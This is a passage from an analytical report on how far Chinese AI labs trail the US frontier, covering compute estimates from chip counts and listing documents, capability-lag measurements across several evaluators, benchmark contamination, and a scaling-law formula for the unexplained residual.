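These figures overstate what Huawei's chips add to training. Half of the 2026 chips are a model with slower memory that Huawei designed to process users' prompts. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as a current Ascend chip by its specifications, but eight to ten times as fast in a large training run, because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

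Large training runs on Chinese chips are nevertheless possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's, and considers Meituan's account technically feasible. LongCat 2.0 performs below the leading models.

### What the listing documents show

National totals don't show how much compute any one lab can use. The firmest evidence for individual labs comes from MiniMax and Z.AI, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending to investors. Unlike a misleading technical report, a misleading listing document can bring legal penalties.

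In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the two companies' research compute spending from these documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs for each company's released models by converting FLOP into chip-hours, at 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training, and pricing each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

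| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

All three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The shares are less certain than the totals because they depend on Epoch AI's estimates of each run. MiniMax's share includes a video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Z.AI's total excludes any research run on hardware it owns, though the company appears to rely mainly on outside providers.

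At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, Z.AI's spending would rent about 8,000 to 16,000 H800s for a year, and MiniMax's about 5,000 to 11,000. MiniMax rents all of its research compute, so counting the chips it owns wouldn't show how large its training runs are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers also don't own the chips they use.

OpenAI spent 14 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, or about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.AI. The gap at any one date was probably larger, because the Chinese figures cover a period several months later and spending was rising fast.

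Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a similar range in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports his view that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute. A lab leader has some reason to stress scarcity because it makes the lab's results look better, but the listing documents support at least the lower part of his range. Lin added that meeting daily demand already takes up the vast majority of Chinese companies' compute.

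### From chips to a ceiling on FLOP

The chip formula from the previous section turns a count of chips into the largest run they could support. Take SemiAnalysis's mix for DeepSeek, which comes to 24,500 H100e. Each H100e performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Assume that every chip works on a single run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30 percent utilization:

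24,500 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This ceiling is about 17 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's final run. Using Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s would double it to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while using the disclosed 2,048 H800s would lower it to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming 15 percent utilization would halve the ceiling, and assuming a 180-day run would double it.

No lab would get close to this ceiling in practice. Labs need most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and DeepSeek shares its chips with a hedge fund. A large training run also needs similar chips with fast connections between them, ideally in one place. Gwern (2024), in *The State of Chinese AI*, argues that the export controls work mainly by preventing such clusters. He guesses that China already had hundreds of thousands of H100s by then, but that they were too scattered, "a dozen here, a thousand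 there", to be of much use for training a frontier model.

China has large clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. But the chips belong to Huawei, and we can't tell from the cluster's size which labs train on it or for how long.

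Other evidence can lower the upper limit on a model's training compute. With 37 billion active parameters, a V3 training run 17 times as large as reported would have needed about 250 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion, and Meituan says it used more than 35 trillion for LongCat. DeepSeek could have used hidden chips and understated V3's compute somewhat, but probably not by a factor of 17.

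### How errors in the chip count move the residual

If a follower lab used h times as much compute as the analyst thinks, its expected capability rises by k × ln h and its residual falls by the same amount. When the residual is expressed as a compute multiplier, the analyst divides it by h. For example, a sixfold residual falls to twofold if the lab secretly used three times the estimated compute.

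Errors in the other direction make the residual look too small. They are easy to make when an analyst starts from chips.

| Error | Estimated compute of the run | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Missing smuggled or rented chips that the lab trained on | Too low | Too large |
| Assuming a shorter run than the real one | Too low | Too large |
| Counting H20s as H100s | Too high | Too small |
| Assuming Huawei chips train as well as their paper speed suggests | Too high | Too small |
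| Treating all of a lab's chips as busy on one run | Too high | Too small |

None of these errors affects an estimate based on parameters and training tokens. If the lab reported its tokens honestly, learning that it has another 10,000 chips doesn't change the estimated compute of its final run or the residual. The extra chips suggest that the lab could have run more experiments, which may have produced better methods, so efficiency gains become a more plausible explanation for the residual.

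### Final runs or research compute

Final-run compute is the right measure for calculating a residual, because analysts fit scaling laws to the compute of individual runs. If an analyst used a follower's entire research compute instead, the scaling law would predict a much better model than the lab could have trained, and the residual would be too small or even negative.

Research compute matters more for judging how a lab got its methods or how long it can keep up, because labs find efficiency gains by running experiments. Z.AI spent about an eighteenth as much as OpenAI on final runs and about a twenty-third as much on research compute. If Z.AI's methods are as efficient as OpenAI's, it got them with far fewer experiments. It might have chosen its experiments better, learned from published work, or copied ideas from stronger labs.

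Denain and Wu point out that a lab behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments, since it can see what has worked for others. Followers would therefore use a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.AI's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share, and so is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to establish whether the prediction holds.

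Spending is also an imperfect measure of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final training run, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations. If chips sit idle for a similar share of the time at each lab, this affects comparisons between labs less than comparisons between a lab's research and its own final runs.

Comparing one lab's research compute with another's final training runs exaggerates the gap, as happened with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute by the $27 million that Z.AI spent on final runs gives a ratio of nearly 190. The ratio is 18 when both figures cover final runs and 23 when both cover research compute.

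## Measuring the follower's capability

Any error in measuring a follower model's capability becomes an error in the residual. Analysts measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of many of the same models, which makes the index convenient for calculating residuals.

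### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The index uses a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

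On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27 percent, one at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 73 percent. Going from 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 adds only 3. A benchmark that models have nearly solved is therefore a poor way to tell which of them is better.

A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

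The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

A model needs only four benchmark results to get a score, and some scores are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking has an ECI of 145.1, with a range of 142.8 to 147.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has almost the same score, 145.3, but a wider range of 139.8 to 153.2. If k is 5 points, as in the toy example, an error of 2 points changes the compute multiplier by a factor of 1.5, and an error of 8 points changes it by a factor of 5.

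### What a single number hides

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though the lowest was 0.46. Some correlation is inevitable because each benchmark is an input to the index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the same data without assuming a single scale. One general factor explained about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor separated models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, which fits the company's focus on coding.

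The article considers two reasons why one factor explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or labs may be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. If the second is true, a follower lab could raise its ECI by working through the skills that benchmarks cover, and its model would still be weak at everything else.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how uneven a follower model's capabilities can be. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it led a ranking of models on web page design and matched the best American model at writing efficient code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

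### How far behind the followers are

Capability lag is the time between the frontier reaching a follower model's level of capability and the follower's release. It is easier to picture than a difference in index points, and most public claims about followers use it.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The average covers every day in the period, not just release dates, so it includes the time spent waiting for the next Chinese model. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4.

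Epoch AI (2026) found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the frontier. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so comparing open with closed models is similar to comparing China with the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent measurement of the lag, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights on November 4, and it grew by one day each day after that, although neither model changed.

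The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested about two months. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it.

Three other sources cover the same models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Both scaling01 and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI for Kimi K3.

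| Model | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 | CAISI |
| | Short cyber tasks | 5 | UK AISI |
| | CAISI's test suite | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| | Short cyber tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| | CAISI's test suite | About 6 | CAISI |
| | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 | UK AISI |
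| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| | ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| | ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 | scaling01 |

For each model, the longest lag is at least twice the shortest. Sources also disagree about whether followers are catching up. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed to 4 to 7 months. But *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the overall gap had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

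### Why the lags differ

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01, who considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Followers do well in these areas. Interconnects predicts that coding will be the one field where open models stay close behind, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works.

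CAISI's weights have the opposite effect. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and equal weight to the benchmarks within each field. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each of these benchmarks counts for a fifth of the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on three of the nine benchmarks, which together carry half the weight. On the other six, the two models are within 5 points of each other, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is ahead on four.

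The eight-month lag depends on counting cyber and abstract reasoning as heavily as mathematics, and other weights would be just as reasonable. This doesn't mean that CAISI chose its benchmarks to make DeepSeek look bad, since it committed to them before seeing the results.

Two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a match. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts a follower as having caught up unless the older model is significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the follower has to score higher. In comparing China and the United States, Epoch AI instead treats scores within 1 point as equal. In December 2025, Qwen3-Max was 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, so a slightly looser rule would have counted them as equal and shortened the lag by however long o3 held the lead.

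An analyst can also fit a line through each group's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids depending on exact release dates, but it can hide a real jump. Kimi K3 was somewhat ahead of the Chinese trend, so its lag is 6.1 months by this method, while comparing it with the nearest American models gives about five months.

Raschka dates a model from the day the lab publishes its weights, while scaling01 dates it from the announcement. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, which makes Raschka's lag for that model slightly longer.

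**Looking backward or forward.** The lags above all measure the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level, so it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. They may have caught up sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November, seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have similar estimated ECIs.

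### Whether scores overstate followers

Labs can train their models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and sometimes the benchmark questions end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. In either case, the model's score rises more than its ability to handle new tasks.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is one way to check this because it has new questions every year. If a model learned to answer the 2024 questions without getting much better at mathematics in general, it should do worse on the 2025 exam. People did slightly better in 2025, so the new exam was probably no harder.

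In scores from Artificial Analysis, Chinese models scored an average of 21 percent lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, and Western models scored 10 percent lower. The p-value is 0.09, so a difference this large would appear about 9 percent of the time if there were no real difference between the groups. This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only seven entries are Chinese, and they include two versions of Kimi K2 and two of DeepSeek-V3. Some of the models also came out months after the 2025 exam, so they could have been trained on its questions too.

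Individual models varied widely around these averages. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B lost only 2 percent of its score, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost 21 percent. GPT-4o lost 60 percent, but its original score was only 15 percent, so it dropped 9 percentage points.

Two other sets of scores give less support. In results from the research group GAIR, Chinese models lost 19 percent and Western ones 16 percent. In results from the testing company Vals, the losses were nearly equal, at 11.2 and 10.8 percent. Both sets include many weaker models, whose scores are noisy, so they don't rule out a gap among the best models. But because the gap nearly disappears with a different set of models, it is weak evidence on its own.

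Newer comparisons use private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. For each benchmark, it measures how much earlier a closed model reached each of a series of score levels. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show a similar pattern. The model scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of public science questions, compared with 91 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 44 percent on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, compared with Claude's 60 percent. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so the company doesn't seem to have misreported it.

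These results may also arise because private and public benchmarks often test different skills. PortBench requires long, independent work, while GPQA-Diamond consists of separate questions. A follower that is bad at long tasks would do worse on PortBench even if nobody had tuned it to any test. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in long attacks on simulated networks than in short cyber tasks, even though UK AISI had designed both tests.

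The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also had trouble with one of these networks, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also did badly on a public test that involved turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A weakness on a public test is more likely to be a real gap in skill than a sign of inflated scores elsewhere.

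Private tests can also favor closed models. An evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, but can run an open-weight model on its own chips, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Outside evaluators may also fail to get a model's best performance when they don't know it well. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models.

Tests on new subjects offer another check, because labs have had little reason to prepare for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of how well models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on the ECI, though reasoning about photos is a specialized skill.

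Public benchmarks probably overstate the capability of open-weight models somewhat. Epoch AI agrees and warns that the ECI may understate the gap for this reason. Interconnects assumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American competitors because they want to appear close behind, but calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

### How inflated scores create a false residual

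If the tests overstate a follower's capability by 4 ECI points, the residual also rises by 4 points, because expected capability depends on compute and release date, not on the test results. With k equal to 5, this inflates the compute multiplier by a factor of e^(4/5), or about 2.2. A true multiplier of 2.7 would then look like the sixfold residual in the toy example, and the analyst would look for distillation or better methods to explain an effect of the tests.

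Four points is a plausible estimate of the inflation in the ECI, because the lags on public and private benchmarks differ by about four months and the frontier has gained roughly a point a month. But this estimate is probably too high, because the ECI includes some benchmarks with unpublished questions, such as FrontierMath, and part of the difference in lags comes from the skills being tested.

American labs also tune their models to benchmarks, and GPT-4.1's drop on the AIME is consistent with that. If every lab inflated its scores by the same amount, the scaling law would already include the inflation, and the residual would be correct. The residual can be too large if the follower's scores are more inflated than those of the models used to fit the law, and too small if they are less inflated.

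An analyst can reduce this problem by recalculating the residual using only private benchmarks for both the follower and the models in the fit. If most of the residual disappears, it came from the choice of tests. Few models have enough private results for this, and the smaller set of tests would make each capability estimate less certain.

### Models that labs haven't released

These comparisons all use released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that private models may have reached a given score before any public model did. The true lag between labs is probably longer than the measured one, unless follower labs hold their models back for just as long.

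An unreleased model affects the residual indirectly, through release dates, because it doesn't change the follower's score or training compute. If American labs wait three months before releasing a model and followers wait one, a scaling law based on release dates places American progress two months too late relative to the followers'. If capability rises by one point a month, the follower's expected capability is 2 points too low, which makes the compute multiplier about 1.5 times too large when k is 5.

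## Predicting capability from compute and computing the residual

Scaling laws can predict a follower's capability in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to benchmark scores. Each step adds error, so some analysts fit capability directly against compute.

### From compute to loss

The best-known scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

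loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is for too little training text. DeepMind estimated the constants from the losses of several hundred models, and both exponents were near 0.3.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can shrink one penalty only by letting the other grow. The best compromise for the models DeepMind tested was about 20 tokens per parameter. A lab that keeps to this ratio and uses ten times as much compute cuts each penalty by about 30 percent.

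The law is hard to apply to another lab's model. Its constants depend on the training text and the architecture, so a lab with cleaner data follows a different curve. Many labs also deliberately train a smaller model on more data than the law recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 39. V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while DeepMind's models used all of them. It therefore isn't obvious whether the formula should use V3's total or active parameter count. The prediction is also hard to check, because losses are comparable only between models that predict the same text split into the same tokens.

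### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, while a benchmark tests particular skills, so two models with equal loss can get different scores. Adding mathematical text to the training data may hardly change a model's average loss but greatly improve its scores on mathematics benchmarks. Post-training further weakens the connection between loss and benchmark scores, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to complete tasks rather than to predict text.

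In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, a method that doesn't rely on loss. They used the scores of existing models instead of training a new series. According to the summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they found that a few underlying components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores, and that within certain model families these components increase linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

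A line fitted to one developer's model family shows how much its models improve with more compute, but not how good another developer's models should be, because that developer may get more or less capability from the same compute. For a follower model, this difference in efficiency is part of what people are arguing about.

The choice of metric adds another error. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2025 that it affects how well benchmark results can be predicted. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

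### One equation for capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates compute to capability in a single equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute and k is the scaling slope. The last term, b, is the model's algorithmic quality, which covers everything that makes it better or worse than other models with the same compute, including its architecture and data.

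The ECI rescales the paper's units. In the original units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. One original unit corresponds to 24 to 29 ECI points, judging by the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales.

It is hard to separate k from b. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the gains that came from methods. The paper therefore estimates k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. Three such families had enough data, all made by Meta, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

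At the average slope, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, which is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the ECI scale, 0.168 corresponds to 4 to 5 points, close to the 5 points assumed in the toy example.

Twelve models from one company are a limited basis for a law that analysts apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The paper's alternative fit, a single line through every model with a compute estimate, had a slope of 0.22, with a 95 percent range of 0.19 to 0.24. The range is narrow because the sample is large, but the estimate is probably too high for the reason just given.

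The main analysis excludes distilled models, many of which are small, cheap versions of frontier models that perform better than their own compute would suggest. Including them raises the low-compute end of the line, so extra compute appears to help less. With them included, the analysis could also cover a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had a slope of 0.15, and the average slope fell slightly to 0.1625.

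Labs often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data. The paper's example is o3, which OpenAI may have partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Labs have also trained recent models on unknown amounts of synthetic text. If distillation inside American labs has already raised the frontier trend, a follower's residual includes only the help it received beyond what the trend already reflects.

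### How fast methods improve

Once k is fixed, each model's b is its capability minus k ln F. Among the undistilled models that advanced the frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly rate of algorithmic progress:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, a lab needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

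| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic progress per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The slope k affects the result twice. When k is low, compute growth explains less of the frontier's improvement, so b has to rise faster. Dividing this faster rise by a smaller k then makes the exponent even larger. Across the three families, the results range from 1×, which means no progress, to 50×.

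The high estimates come from Llama 3.1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the model family's low slope as suspect but can't explain it. Distilling the smaller models would have produced such a slope, but the paper reports no known evidence that Meta did this.

Other methods in the paper give different rates. The slope of 0.22 implies progress of 2.7× a year at the capability frontier. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives about 20×. Comparing models with later ones that reached the same capability on less compute gives anything from 2× to 400×, with a median around 10×. A rate of 6× a year is near the middle of these results, but they don't rule out half or twice that.

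The equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. If they help more in large runs, as some probably do, a follower with a small run should gain less from the same methods. The equation would then predict too much capability for the follower and make its residual too small. The paper didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

### The residual multiplier

The same equation gives a formula for the residual. The result below is a calculation from published values, and nobody has tested it against models whose methods and teachers are known.

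Suppose the frontier model used G times as much compute in its final run as the follower, and that both labs have methods of equal quality at the same date. The follower's expected capability is then k ln G below the frontier's. Its measured capability equals what the frontier reached L years earlier. If the frontier gains r units a year, the follower is actually rL below the frontier. The residual is the difference between the expected shortfall and the actual one:

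residual = k ln G − rL

Dividing by k and taking the exponential turns the residual into a compute multiplier:

R = G × exp(−rL/k)

If R is 1, the follower is exactly as capable as its compute and the shared methods predict. A higher value means something else helped it or one of the inputs is wrong. A value below 1 means it did worse than predicted. Since r and k are in the same units, the choice of capability scale doesn't affect R.

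*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the frontier gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 0.67. With k at 0.168, a 26-fold increase in compute would produce the same gain. Better methods account for a factor of about 6 of that increase, and larger training runs account for the remaining factor of 4.5.

For a tenfold gap in final-run compute and the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found, the calculation is:

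R = 10 × exp(−0.55 × 0.583 / 0.168) ≈ 1.5

Seven months of frontier progress is equivalent to a factor of about 6.8 in compute, so the lag accounts for most of the tenfold gap. That leaves only a factor of 1.5 to be explained by distillation, better methods, measurement errors and everything else.

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | R |
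|---|---|
| None (G = 10, L = 7 months, k = 0.168, r = 0.55) | 1.5 |
| k = 0.12, from Llama 3.1 | 0.7 |
| k = 0.20, from Llama 2 | 2.0 |
| k = 0.22, from all models | 2.3 |
| r = 0.689, the rate after April 2024 | 0.9 |
| G = 30 | 4.4 |
| L = 4 months | 3.4 |
| L = 14 months | 0.2 |
| Follower's methods six months late | 3.6 |

Replacing one Meta family with another moves R from below 1 to 2, so whether the follower has any unexplained capability can depend on the uncertain value of k alone.

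The rate of 0.689 comes from a search for a change in the frontier's rate of progress. In the best fit, capability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. This near-doubling fell just short of the paper's threshold for an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same search wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average, so the change could be noise. If the change was real, r should be 0.689 for follower models released since 2025, because r should describe progress during the months the follower is behind. Using that rate removes their residual.

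R is proportional to the compute gap G, so any percentage error in G produces the same percentage error in R. The tenfold gap matches the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, but the o1 figure is a guess, and a thirtyfold gap is well within its margin of error.

The choice of frontier model can matter even more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much. With a seven-month lag, R would be 2.3 against GPT-5 and 18 against Grok 4, although the two American models came out about a month apart and performed similarly. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its capability, so comparing a follower with it makes the follower look more efficient than it is.

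Some of these errors may cancel out, but they can also compound. R is about 0.35 when k is 0.12 and r is 0.689. R is about 13 when k is 0.20, the gap is thirtyfold and the methods are six months late.

### If the follower's methods are late

The formula assumes that both labs have equally good methods at the same date. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. Even if a follower understood a frontier lab's innovations on the day a new model came out, it would still need to train its own model, which might take three months. Usually it would have to work out the innovations first. A small academic team took about seven months to get close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

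If the follower's methods run d years late and b rises by g units a year, the follower's expected capability is lower by gd. The formula becomes:

R = G × exp((gd − rL)/k)

With g at 0.297, a six-month delay multiplies R by about 2.4, which raises the central estimate from 1.5 to 3.6. A three-month delay raises it to 2.3. The residual grows because the follower reached the same capability with worse methods, which leaves more for distillation or other help to explain.

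If a follower's methods are as far behind the frontier as its capability, R is the compute of the older frontier model it matches divided by the follower's own compute. When both are seven months behind, R is about 4. By these estimates, the compute used in the frontier's final training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a frontier model from seven months ago used about four times the follower's compute, compared with ten times for today's frontier model.

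As in the toy example, that factor of four includes the algorithmic progress made in the meantime. If the follower's lab had access to the newer methods, only a factor of 1.5 is left to explain.

### Whether a compute lead gives an equal capability lead

In May 2026, after touring 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View inferred unexplained efficiency from how many years Chinese labs trail in compute. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) (roughly, "American AI experts visit Chinese labs") carries a Chinese translation of their argument.

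Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had three times as much deployable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. China's capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore about where America's had been two years earlier. Assuming that China uses half its compute to serve customers, they put its training compute at the American level of mid-2023. If capability depends on compute, Chinese models should be at least two years behind. But DeepSeek puts the lag at three to six months, and CAISI puts it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the smaller gap to efficiency, and say Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the original scaling law predicts.

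As Huxiu notes, the two-year prediction assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant, but efficiency has improved. A Chinese lab that trained a model in late 2025 with as much compute as an American lab had in mid-2023 could use the published methods of 2025. The American models of mid-2023 were trained with worse methods as well as less compute than their successors, so they are the wrong comparison.

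By the estimates above, 0.297 of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units came from better methods and 0.253 from more compute. If everyone shares the methods, a one-year lead in training compute should give a capability lead of only 0.253/0.55 years, or about five and a half months. A two-year compute lead should give a capability lead of 11 months, and a three-year lead about 17 months. With the separate Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 estimates, the capability lead from a two-year compute lead ranges from 7 to 13 months.

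An analyst can also start from the eightfold gap and skip the conversion into years. Setting R to 1 gives the lag that a compute gap should produce when methods are shared:

L = k ln G / r

For an eightfold gap, the expected lag is 7.6 months, close to CAISI's eight months. It is shorter than 11 months because the two calculations assume different growth rates. Azhar and Petrovic's figures imply that American capacity grew about 2.8-fold a year, while the fitted equation implies 4.5-fold annual growth for the frontier's final runs.

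With an eightfold gap, an eight-month lag gives an R of 0.9, and a three-month lag gives 3.5. For R to be between four and seven, Chinese models would have to be less than two and a half months behind. Shared algorithmic progress therefore explains much of what Azhar and Petrovic attribute to Chinese efficiency, and all of it if CAISI's estimate of the lag is right.

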